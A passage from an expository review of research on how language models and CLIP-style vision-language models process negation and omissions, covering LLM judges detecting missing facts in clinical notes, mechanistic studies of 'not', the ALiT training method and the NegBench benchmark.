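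The first test measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below its correct version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.50. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge sees only one note. When tested that way, the best design that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of correct ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Rewording the prompt or asking eight times didn't produce a usable detector.

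Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench's explanation that a gap has no key for attention to match, but they don't examine attention themselves. They argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to check. They therefore have one model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, instead of answering one general question about what is missing.

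To find out why this helps, the group changed one part of the task at a time, using 131 omissions set aside for testing.

| What the judge does | Score on omissions |
|---|---|
| Gives the whole note one score | 0.570 |
| The same, with the list of facts | 0.634 |
| The same, with more reasoning but no list | 0.670 |
| The same, with both | 0.699 |
| Decides whether each fact is present, without extra reasoning | 0.786 |

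The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement, and separate verdicts account for the rest. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single run with the list, and the three runs without it ranged from 0.508 to 0.603.

The result makes sense in terms of the ReLU(c − p) neuron, where c is what should be there and p is whether it is. A judge asked an open question about omissions has to come up with every c itself, whereas a judge given the list only has to decide p for each item.

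The verdicts on individual facts also have to be kept separate, not averaged. A typical list has about 38 facts, so one omission barely changes the average. Correct notes covered 95.3% of their facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. With the false-alarm rate held at 2.1%, a cut-off on the share of facts covered caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts.

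On the full set, this rule caught 24.6% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote that prompt and arrived at the same strategy without the group building it in. The prompt worked only when the judge had room to reason, because otherwise it couldn't carry out the steps.

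Fox and colleagues built their test notes from lists of facts, which could favour a method that also works from such lists. A simpler method with different prompts and facts from a different model scored 0.801 on the same omissions, so the advantage isn't specific to their pipeline. A physician reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which judge had given which answer and sided with the pipeline in all ten, although that physician was one of the authors.

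Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the rule caught none, because checking for the fact turns up the other mention.

Checking the transcript's facts against the note also does little to reveal added or altered content in the note. On these errors, the fact-by-fact pipeline scored 0.661, compared with 0.939 for the best ordinary judge. Catching both kinds of error requires a second check of each statement in the note against the transcript.

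## How language models compute "not"

Unlike a deleted line, which leaves no token, a denial appears in the text as a word. But "not" is difficult because it doesn't suggest any particular answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, contrast it with a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely and the model can add up their effects.

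A language model can't correctly complete both "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "a mammal" by having each word add fixed amounts to the scores for "frog" and "dog". Suppose that without "not", "frog" leads by 4 when the prompt has "amphibian", and "dog" leads by 4 when it has "mammal". To reverse both results, "not" would have to add over 4 more to "dog" than to "frog" in the first case, and over 4 more to "frog" than to "dog" in the second. No fixed contribution can do both, so the effect of "not" has to depend on what it applies to.

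### Suppressing gases or promoting solids

Zhou and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how a language model completes prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". The suppression hypothesis is that the model first promotes words that fit X, then suppresses those with property Y. The construction hypothesis is that it builds a representation of "not Y" as a whole, which promotes suitable answers.

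Suppose the prompt asks for a material that is not a gas at room temperature, and that construction turns "not gas" into "solid". The scores below are invented.

| | Oxygen | Helium | Silver | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "not" has any effect | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Suppression: gases lowered by 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Construction: solids raised by 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

An experiment that compares only silver with oxygen can't separate the hypotheses, because both predict that silver will rank higher. Adding water separates them, because water is also a correct answer, but a model that has turned "not gas" into "solid" ranks it below both gases.

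In logic, "not a dog" covers everything that isn't a dog, but in conversation a denial usually suggests a few familiar alternatives. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017), in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, observe that "This is not a dog" goes more naturally with "it is a wolf" than with "it is a screwdriver". They collected people's ratings of such alternatives and found that a simple measure, the similarity of the contexts in which the two words occur, predicted the ratings well.

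Kruszewski and colleagues also review earlier proposals for negating a word's vector. One removes the part of the vector along the denied word's direction, leaving zero there, as in a zero code. Another separates a word's topic from its value and reverses only the value. If "gas" is (3, 2), where 3 stands for "state of matter" and 2 for gas as opposed to solid, then "not gas" is (3, −2). This signed code keeps the topic but has no obvious place for liquids. It works even less well for "not blue", because blue has many alternatives and no opposite.

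Earlier work on language models favoured suppression. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied models that list several answers to one question, such as the cities of a country. The models first promoted all the answers and then suppressed the ones they had already given.

Zhou and colleagues cite neuroscience studies to support construction, but one of these studies fits suppression at least as well. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024), Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 78 people who rated phrases such as "not good" on a scale from bad to good. The cursor moved first towards "good" and then towards "bad", but never ended as close to the "bad" end of the scale as it did for "bad" itself. In a second experiment, a decoder could still identify the adjective after "not" from brain recordings,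 but less accurately. Zuanazzi and colleagues conclude that negation weakens the adjective's representation rather than turning it into its opposite.

### The right shift, but often the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues built 648 pairs of prompts from 162 questions, each phrased four ways. They wrote half of the questions by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4. Each pair contains a negated prompt and an affirmative one, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". Each prompt has one chosen answer, here "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the affirmative one.

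The group tested six base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. Each has about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model scores the right answer above the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which replacing "indeed" with "not" shifts the scores towards the negated answer. If "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points with "indeed" and by 1 point with "not", the scores have shifted towards "dog", but the model still gets the negated prompt wrong.

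| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The models almost always respond to "not", but often too weakly to change the answer. The particular answers tested explain little of this weakness, since averaging the scores of several right and several wrong answers raised accuracy on negated prompts by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

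Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have an internal mechanism that processes negation correctly. High sensitivity is weak evidence for that, because even a tiny drop in the lead of "frog" counts. Some of the shift may also come from "indeed" strengthening "frog", and the comparison includes no neutral prompt, such as "An animal is a", to show how much. Stronger evidence comes from the group's study of the internals of two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each.

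### Moving "not" onto the denied phrase

The first step takes place at the last token of Y, such as "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues collected the residual stream there for the negated and affirmative versions of each prompt. They reduced each activation to the two dimensions with the most variation across prompts, then found the direction in that plane that best separates the two versions. This direction separated pairs held out from the fitting almost perfectly by layer 4.

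Before the first attention layer, the token "amphibian" has the same activation whether "not" or "indeed" comes before it. Any later difference must come through attention, so the probe shows that information about "not" reaches that token, but not that the model uses it.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, ran the missing intervention, though on a different task, translation. They took 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". For each model, they averaged the difference between the paired sentences' activations, either at the negated verb or at the end of the sentence, depending on which worked better. They added the resulting direction to the token activations of new sentences while the model translated them. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction to affirmative English sentences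 produced a negated translation with otherwise similar content in 94.9% of cases. Subtracting it from negated sentences removed the negation in 91.0%. Random directions typically had no effect.

A single SAE feature did nearly as well in the same model, scoring 83.8% for adding negation and 91.0% for removing it. This feature is active on tokens in negated contexts, regardless of what is being negated. It responds to something present in the text, as the feature for the word "absent" does.

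Translation is an easier test of negation than Zhou and colleagues' prompts, because the model only has to express the denial in another language, not work out what an animal might be if it isn't an amphibian. But the direction seems to carry more than an instruction to write "not". The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested translated a Chinese negation with an antonym or a prefix, as in "unwilling", in 44 cases. Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of these, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

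Zhou and colleagues think it plausible that the activation at Y is roughly the sum of Y's usual representation and a "not" direction. If so, it doesn't match any of the four codes for absence. In the two-neuron example, where (3, 0) means that the text mentions a window, a denied window would be (3, 3), with the "window" neuron still fully active and the second neuron marking the denial. An unmentioned window would be (0, 0). The two activations differ, but a monitor that read only the "window" neuron would report a window in "The room had no window".

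The arrangement also depends on attaching "not" to the right words. In Zhou and colleagues' templates, Y always comes right after "not" and ends the phrase, so the model hardly has to work out the scope of the negation, meaning the words it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B on scope in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*.

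Yanaka and Yamamoto showed each model ten worked examples of a task and extracted from the model's activations a vector that summarises the task. They then inserted this vector while the model processed a new sentence without examples. The vector restored up to about 80–90% of the answers the model had got right with examples when the task was to find the negation word, but between 0% and 50% when the task was to find its scope. The models may lack a compact, reusable representation of scope, but Yanaka and Yamamoto note that the difference could also arise solely because the scope task usually requires an answer of several words.

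### Carrying the denial to the output position

The model predicts the next word at the last token of the prompt, so the information at Y has to reach that token. Zhou and colleagues used two interventions to find the layers where this happens.

In path patching, researchers ran the model on the affirmative prompt and saved each attention layer's output at the last token. They then ran it on the negated prompt, replaced the attention output in a few neighbouring layers with the saved version and let the MLPs recompute. If the top answer changed from "dog" to "frog", those layers carried information that the negated answer depends on.

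The results of path patching are ambiguous because it both removes information about "not amphibian" and adds information from the affirmative prompt. The second intervention only removes information, by restricting the last token's attention to itself and the first token (the usual attention sink) in a window of layers. In Llama and Mistral, these two tokens already receive 78–80% of the last token's attention, so the change is fairly mild.

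Both methods pointed to the middle layers of the network. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the group blocked attention around layer 14. They ran these tests with several answers per prompt, which raises the starting accuracy and makes such drops easier to see. The result shows that the last token needs something from earlier tokens at this depth, but not whether attention delivers a finished representation of "not amphibian" or the information needed to build one.

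### Reading "solid" out of "not gas"

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to interpret attention's output. This method treats an intermediate vector as the model's final activation and multiplies it by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector promotes tokens with high scores and suppresses those with low scores.

When Y was "gas", the attention output promoted "solid". For "in Asia" it promoted "America", and for "located near the ocean" it promoted "inland". To count such cases, the group recorded the ten most promoted tokens at each layer from 10 to 18 in the negated prompts. They then asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which tokens were related to "not Y". It found at least one in more than 80% of the prompts. The same procedure with the ten most suppressed tokens found words related to Y in more than 30% of the prompts.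 When Y was "Europe", the attention output suppressed "Europeans" and "european". Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14, where blocking attention does the most damage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction contributes more.

The match with layer 14 supports the claim that both effects contribute to the answer. Comparing 80% with 30% gives much weaker evidence that construction dominates, because the criterion for construction is easier to meet. Each prompt supplies 90 promoted tokens, and one suitable token is enough for the prompt to count. For "not in Asia", any place outside Asia would qualify, whereas evidence of suppression has to concern Asia itself. The annotator's instructions exclude speculative connections, but in their worked example "commercial" and "Remaining" count as possible evidence for "not biodegradable".

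The count for suppression is also probably too low. If attention lowers the score for "frog" from 3 to −1, the model's answer may change even though "frog" is still far from the ten lowest scores in a vocabulary of many thousands. A head can also weaken an answer by promoting it less, as *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports, and a list of suppressed tokens won't show that.

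A more basic problem is that the annotator saw only negated prompts. "Solid" and "gas" often occur together, so the attention output might also promote "solid" after "is indeed a gas". Running the same count on the affirmative prompts would show how much of the 80% depends on "not".

The way attention works makes this check important. Suppose the activation at "gas" is the sum of a vector g for "gas" and a vector n for "not". Apart from rescaling, an attention head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix M, and

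M(g + n) = Mg + Mn

The first part is the same with "indeed" as with "not", and the second is the same for every Y, so neither can mean "solid because it isn't a gas". If "solid" appears because of the negation, then either the MLPs combined "not" with "gas" before attention moved the result, or "not" changed how strongly the heads attend to "gas". Zhou and colleagues' experiments don't show which of these happens.

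### MLP layers that promote matching answers

After layer 14, Llama still has to turn a general idea such as "solid" into an answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that do this by measuring how much each one raises the score of the negated answer relative to the affirmative one. Suppose an MLP layer adds 1.5 to the score for "dog" and 0.3 to the score for "frog" in the negated prompt, but 0.4 and 0.9 in the affirmative prompt. It contributes 1.2 to the difference between the scores in the negated prompt and −0.5 in the affirmative one, so negation shifts its contribution by 1.7 towards "dog".

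The group made this comparison twice, once with the affirmative prompt and once with a run on the negated prompt in which they blocked attention. MLP layers from about 17 to 25 ranked high both times. The second comparison links these layers to what attention delivered.

A pretrained SAE then split the output of each MLP layer into features. The logit lens gave these results for three of them:

| Denied property | Promoted by attention | Promoted by the MLP feature |
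|---|---|---|
| Gas at room temperature | solid | metal, silver, metallic |
| In Asia | America | England, London, USA, Paris, UK |
| Biodegradable | remaining | plastic, trash, litter, cleanup |

The second row suggests that the logit lens can make a representation look narrower than it is. London and Paris aren't in America, so the model can't simply have replaced "not in Asia" with "in America". "America" may be the highest-scoring word for a representation that covers many well-known places outside Asia. Such a representation would be broader than a single alternative but narrower than the full logical complement.

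The evidence for this step comes from a small sample. Zhou and colleagues examined about 20 prompts, with roughly 50 features each, and found interpretable features that promote the answer in only 8 prompts, 13 features in total. In the other prompts, the features were uninterpretable or the answer was attributed to the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The group also didn't switch off the 13 features to see whether the answers changed.

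### Late attention that brings back the wrong answer

Although the models have some mechanism for "not", they still complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Zhou and colleagues attribute such errors to attention heads in later layers that respond to associations, such as the one between "fly" and "bird", and not to the negation. They call these "shortcut heads".

To test this, they blocked attention at the last token from a chosen layer through the final layer. The table shows each model's best result and the layer where the blocking began.

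| Model | Accuracy, negated | With late attention blocked | Blocked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | Layer 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | Layer 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | Layer 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | Layer 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | Layer 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | Layer 21 of 32 |

Removing part of a network usually makes it worse, so the gain from blocking late attention in all six models is good evidence that this attention works against the negated answer. Blocking attention from the same layer onward left accuracy on affirmative prompts close to normal. In Llama, blocking only a narrow window around layer 17 also helped. The harmful attention therefore comes just after the attention around layer 14 that the negated answer depends on.

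Shortcuts explain only part of the problem. In Llama, the intervention removed about a third of the errors on negated prompts, but the model still chose the wrong answer out of two 32% of the time. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the group chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure the gain. They also blocked whole layers, so the experiment doesn't identify individual shortcut heads, and some heads in those layers may help.

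Accuracy near 50% on negated prompts could mean that a model is guessing, or that its handling of negation competes with a bias towards the affirmative answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for evidence of this bias in OLMo-2 checkpoints from across pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing wouldn't produce this drop, but learning associations before learning to apply "not" to them would. The same checkpoints were sensitive to negation from early on. The timing suggests that the shortcuts form early in pretraining, although the group didn't trace the heads themselves across the checkpoints.

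A similar conflict occurs when a prompt forbids a word. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that a few attention heads in the middle layers amplify the forbidden word while earlier layers suppress it.

### Heads that affect negation in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, searched for individual heads in GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 12 layers. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, such as "likes" and "capital of". For each pair, they measured how the probability P of the same target word t changes:

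score = log P(t after the affirmative text) − log P(t after the negated text)

The paper counts a negative score as correct and a positive one as a failure. By this standard, GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capitals. Its average score was 2.04, which means the target was nearly eight times as likely after the affirmative text as after the negated text. But if the target is "Paris" and the text is "The capital of France is", the model should give the target a lower probability after "not". The failure rates make sense only if the target fits the negated sentence better than the affirmative one, which the score's definition doesn't ensure.

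The interventions are easier to interpret because they change only the run on the negated text. The group replaced each head's output in that run with its output from the affirmative run. The largest effects came from a few heads in layers 4 to 6. Setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the score, which means the target became less likely after the negated text. Removing random heads had little effect.

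In what the paper calls a rescue, the group then gave the silenced heads their outputs from the affirmative run. The score moved further from its original value. This fits the test's design, since restoring the original behaviour would require outputs from the negated run. The two tests show that the heads influence the target's probability, but not that they compute negation. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that, in their templates, the heads may mainly bias the model toward affirmative statements, so removing them could help it follow "not". In that case, the heads would resemble the shortcut heads in Zhou and colleagues' account more than a mechanism for negation.

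The effect almost disappeared in natural text. On xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs, removing the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. This changed the target's probability by less than 1%, in the opposite direction from the change on the templates.

Both studies find that attention near the middle of the network affects how a model responds to "not". The GPT-2 study can't distinguish suppression from construction because it measures the probability of a single word, which would fall whether the model suppressed that word or promoted its competitors.

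## Why models repeat what they were told to exclude

The first tests of this problem used BERT, a language model that fills in a hidden word. In *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger hid the category in sentences such as "A robin is a bird". BERT filled in the right word, but it gave the same word when the sentence began "A robin is not a". Ettinger cautioned that her test sets were small, but Kassner and Schütze found much the same in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019). According to *This is not correct!* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023), they also found that BERT completed negated sentences correctly after further training on a negation task. BERT could therefore learn to use "not", but its original training hadn't taught it to.

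Models from 2026 still make this error. Yoon and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", from six existing collections about facts, invented worlds and images. The negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model answered the original question correctly, the group checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. If it didn't, they checked whether the new answer was at least the right kind of thing, such as a city.

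| Model | Correct on original question | Same answer after negation | New answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
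| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |

The figures for Llama and OLMo leave out the two image collections, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The true error rates may also be higher than those in the third column, because the group didn't check whether new answers were factually correct. If a footballer also worked as a coach, "coach" would be accepted as an answer to what his occupation is not.

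Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. They also favoured certain answers to negated questions. A model that favours Paris, for example, does well on "What is not the capital of Spain?" but badly on the same question about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and question set that could be compared, repetition was more common when the original answer was also the one the model favoured.

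### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues studied how a model gets from "Madrid" to "Paris" by examining cases where negation had worked, mainly in Gemma 3-12B. As the model processed the negated question, they replaced parts of its computation with the values from the original question. They measured how far this reversed the effect of "not" on the model's preference between "Madrid" and "Paris". A score of 100% would mean the preference had returned to its original value.

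Information about "not" first reached the words "the capital of". Blocking this step in layers 8–11 reversed 15.1% of the effect. The information then moved from those and other words to the last token, with the largest effects in layers 22–25. Very little went directly from "not" to the last token (1.3%). This route resembles the one Zhou and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral.

The group took the last-token activation for each negated question and subtracted the activation for the original question. At layer 22, these differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean, even though the questions had different answers. So at this layer the model mostly represents that the question is negated and has not yet selected "Paris" as the answer. Subtracting the mean difference from the activation restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Like the "not" direction in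 the translation experiments, the mean difference marks the negation and doesn't represent the absence of Madrid.

The direction mattered less in some other models. In the main comparison, subtracting it raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3-4B but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B, and it made no difference in Llama (19.6% and 19.7%). The choice of layer explains part of this. At an earlier layer in Llama, removing the direction reversed 21.0% of the effect on the model's preferences, though the model still gave its original answer in only about a fifth of cases.

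In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues describe three changes that follow the negation signal:

- **Some attention heads retrieve "Madrid" less strongly.** One head in layer 31 normally attends to "Spain" and promotes "Madrid". After "not", it attends to "Spain" much less.
- **Other heads preserve the type of answer.** They attend more to "the capital of" and promote cities in general.
- **Some MLP neurons promote a favourite city.** They tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was.

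Restoring the outputs of five selected attention heads to their values on the original question reversed 21.4% of the effect of "not", compared with 2.1% for random heads. Restoring 256 selected neurons reversed 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Restoring both sets reversed 35.2%, so most of the effect passes through other parts of the model.

The separate roles are less certain than the overall effect. Restoring only what the layer-31 head takes from "Spain" reversed just 0.8% of the effect. The group describes a head in layer 25 as supporting the answer type, but removing its output made the original answer more than four times as likely, which suggests that the head helps suppress "Madrid".

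The neurons suppress answers as well as promote them. Doubling their response to negation made the original answer, "Madrid", nearly 4,000 times less likely. It also made the alternative, "Paris", almost three times less likely, so "Paris" gained only relative to "Madrid".

### When suppression is too weak

An example with invented scores shows how this mechanism can fail. Suppose "not" always lowers the original answer's score by 4 and raises the score of "Paris" by 2, and every incorrect city starts at 4.

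| Question | Original answer | "Paris" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the capital of Spain, less confident | Madrid: 9 → 5 | 4 → 6 | Paris |
| Not the capital of Spain, more confident | Madrid: 11 → 7 | 4 → 6 | Madrid |
| Not the capital of France | Paris: 9 → 7 | 9 → 7 | Paris |

Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of how people understand negation, in which knowing that Madrid is Spain's capital helps a person rule it out. In the example, a model that has learned this fact better is more likely to get the negated question wrong.

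To see whether real failures look like this, the group compared cases where the model succeeded with cases where it repeated its answer. In successful cases, "not" reduced the layer-31 head's attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its answer, attention fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. The same difference appeared when one form of negation worked and another failed on the same question. So the model still responds to "not" when it fails, but less strongly.

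The group then tried to strengthen suppression in the cases where the model had repeated the excluded answer. Removing the information that five attention heads took from the answer-related words changed 5.1% of these answers. Doubling the neurons' response changed 41.4%, and doing both changed 42.4%. Weak suppression therefore explains many of the failures, but strengthening it fixed fewer than half.

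It also isn't clear why confidence makes repetition more likely. On the original questions, the selected heads in Gemma 3-4B supported the answer less strongly in cases that later failed, and in the other three models the difference was too uncertain to interpret. These results don't support the obvious explanation that the heads retrieve a well-known answer more strongly, so there is more to suppress.

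### Training a larger correction

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which asks for a larger correction when the model was more confident. Let s be the model's scores for possible answers to the original question and s′ its scores for the negated one. The training target is

target = s + β(s′ − s)

With β = 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. A larger β amplifies the change that "not" already causes. The method uses the smallest β from 1 to 20 at which some alternative leads the original answer by at least the margin the original answer previously had over the next-best answer.

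Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes these to 8 and 7. "Paris" must now lead by 4, the margin "Madrid" had originally. The target scores multiply the changes caused by "not" (−2 and +1) by a factor β, giving 10 − 2β for "Madrid" and 6 + β for "Paris". A lead of 4 for "Paris" requires a β of about 2.7, so the targets are about 4.7 and 8.7. A second part of the training objective penalises changes to the model's answers when there is no negation.

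The group trained Gemma 3-12B on one of six collections of factual questions, then tested it on new questions from that collection and on the other five. They also tried three standard methods. In the table, "variety" is the percentage of answers that differ from the most common one.

| Training | Answer changed, same collection | Answer changed, other collections | Right kind, other collections | Variety, other collections |
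|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on sample alternatives | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalty on the original answer | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Preference for the alternative | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

ALiT was the only method that made models change their answers without a large loss of either relevance or variety. Fine-tuning on sample alternatives mostly taught the model to repeat a new answer. On the collection used for training, one answer made up about 92% of responses within a typical category. ALiT slightly lowered the average score on four general tests, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

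One of the reported results doesn't fit the others. A test of whether ALiT makes favourites worse split the questions by whether the original answer was also the model's favourite. After ALiT, the model changed its answer in 40.2% of cases when the original answer was its favourite and 67.1% when it wasn't. The overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6% are higher than both figures, so neither can be an ordinary average of them. Unless the split analysis weighted the questions differently, one of the figures is wrong, so the claim that ALiT also helps with favourites needs checking.

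### "Not a gas" and "not the capital of Spain"

Zhou and colleagues concluded that construction, such as turning "not a gas" into "solid", matters more than suppression. Yoon and colleagues also found promotion, but it depends less on which word is excluded. "Solid" is a response to "gas" in particular, whereas the neurons that promote "Paris" would do much the same if the excluded city were Rome.

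This difference may come from the kinds of questions asked. Many of Zhou and colleagues' prompts denied a property that has one familiar counterpart, which a model may have learned to associate with the denial. No familiar concept covers every city except Madrid. The model can only make "Madrid" less likely and choose from hundreds of equally good answers, so a general preference for Paris has more influence on its choice.

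Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues examined base models by counting suggestive words, while Yoon and colleagues examined models trained to follow instructions by measuring changes in answer preference. A fair test would give one model both kinds of question. If the number of obvious alternatives explains the difference, the words the model promotes should depend on the excluded answer for "not a gas" but not for "not the capital of Spain".

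The two explanations of failure overlap. A head that still attends to "Spain" and promotes "Madrid" after "not" would count as one of Zhou and colleagues' shortcut heads, and Yoon and colleagues describe the same kind of conflict as incomplete suppression. But removing the contributions of their five heads fixed only about 5% of failures, so if such heads are responsible, there must be many more.

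### Are these questions fair?

Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?". Almost every city is a correct answer, and strictly speaking so is anything that isn't a city. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to filter negated questions like this, with instructions to judge whether they were grammatical and unambiguous but not whether they sounded natural. The filter removed 17% of them, often because "never" changed the meaning, as in "What is never the capital of India?", which could be a question about history. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed unanimously in only 77% of cases on whether the negation covered the whole original question.

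A person might reasonably take the "not" for a typing error and answer "Madrid". This would also explain why confident models repeat the excluded answer more often, since a reader who is sure of the capital has more reason to suspect an error. The group also wrote a version of each question with an instruction asking for an incorrect option. That version could have separated the two explanations, but the group removed it from the benchmark.

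Repeating "Madrid" can still fairly be counted as a failure to follow the text, because it is a wrong answer to the question as written and a model can instead point out a possible mistake in the question. However, the 37–71% range doesn't measure how often models fail to follow more natural exclusions, such as a request for a European capital other than Madrid. This objection affects the internal measurements less, because they show what "not" changes in the model whether or not people ask questions like those in the test.

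### Why a caption without a dog can match a picture of one

Image search has more natural examples, such as "a beach with no people". Many image search systems use CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder outputs a single vector of length 1, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors measures how well an image and a caption match. CLIP trains on large batches of captioned images and learns to give each image a higher similarity to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

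This training does little to teach CLIP to separate "a dog" from "no dog". If a batch contains pictures of a dog, a bridge and a pizza, the nouns are enough to match every caption to its picture. CLIP would benefit from "not" only if the same batch contained captions such as "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", which is rare according to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026). Negations are also rare in the training data as a whole, because people usually caption what a picture shows. At most 0.7% of the captions contain one, according to earlier work cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026).

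Suppose the first number in a vector stands for "beach" and the second for "people". A crowded beach is (0.71, 0.71) and an empty one is (1, 0). The query is "a beach with no people".

| Vector for the query | Similarity to crowded beach | Similarity to empty beach |
|---|---|---|
| "No" ignored: (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| "People" reversed: (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0.71 |

If the text encoder ignores "no", a search that includes "no people" gives worse results than one that doesn't mention people. A signed code in the text encoder would fix this example, even though the image encoder uses a zero code and has no signal for the absence of people.

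### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which tests how well vision-language models handle negation, using about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In the retrieval task, the model searches for an image using a caption that also mentions something absent. In the multiple-choice task, it chooses the correct description from four options, with descriptions such as "This image includes a dog but not a cat".

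On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, CLIP ranked the right image among its top five for 54.8% of ordinary captions and 48.0% of negated ones. On the multiple-choice questions, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

CLIP's average score is near chance, but its errors are systematic. On one set of photographs, it scored 82% when the right answer was affirmative and 3%, much worse than random guessing, when the right answer was a plain negation. If a picture shows a dog and the correct option is "This image does not include a cat", a model that ignores "not" will prefer the wrong option "This image does not include a dog", because that option mentions what is in the picture.

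The retrieval scores are harder to interpret because COCO contains many similar pictures, and only one counts as correct for each query. Sammani and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether each retrieved image showed the right scene and lacked the excluded object. CLIP's first result showed the right scene for 47.2% of queries, and it also lacked the excluded object for 40.3%. The excluded object was therefore absent in about 85% of the results that showed the right scene. Many pictures of kitchens have no people in them anyway, so a query such as "a kitchen with no person" mostly tests whether the model can find a kitchen.

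### What happens to "no" inside CLIP

CLIP's text encoder keeps some information about the word "no". Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, gave CLIP pictures with captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". It scored the correct caption higher 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

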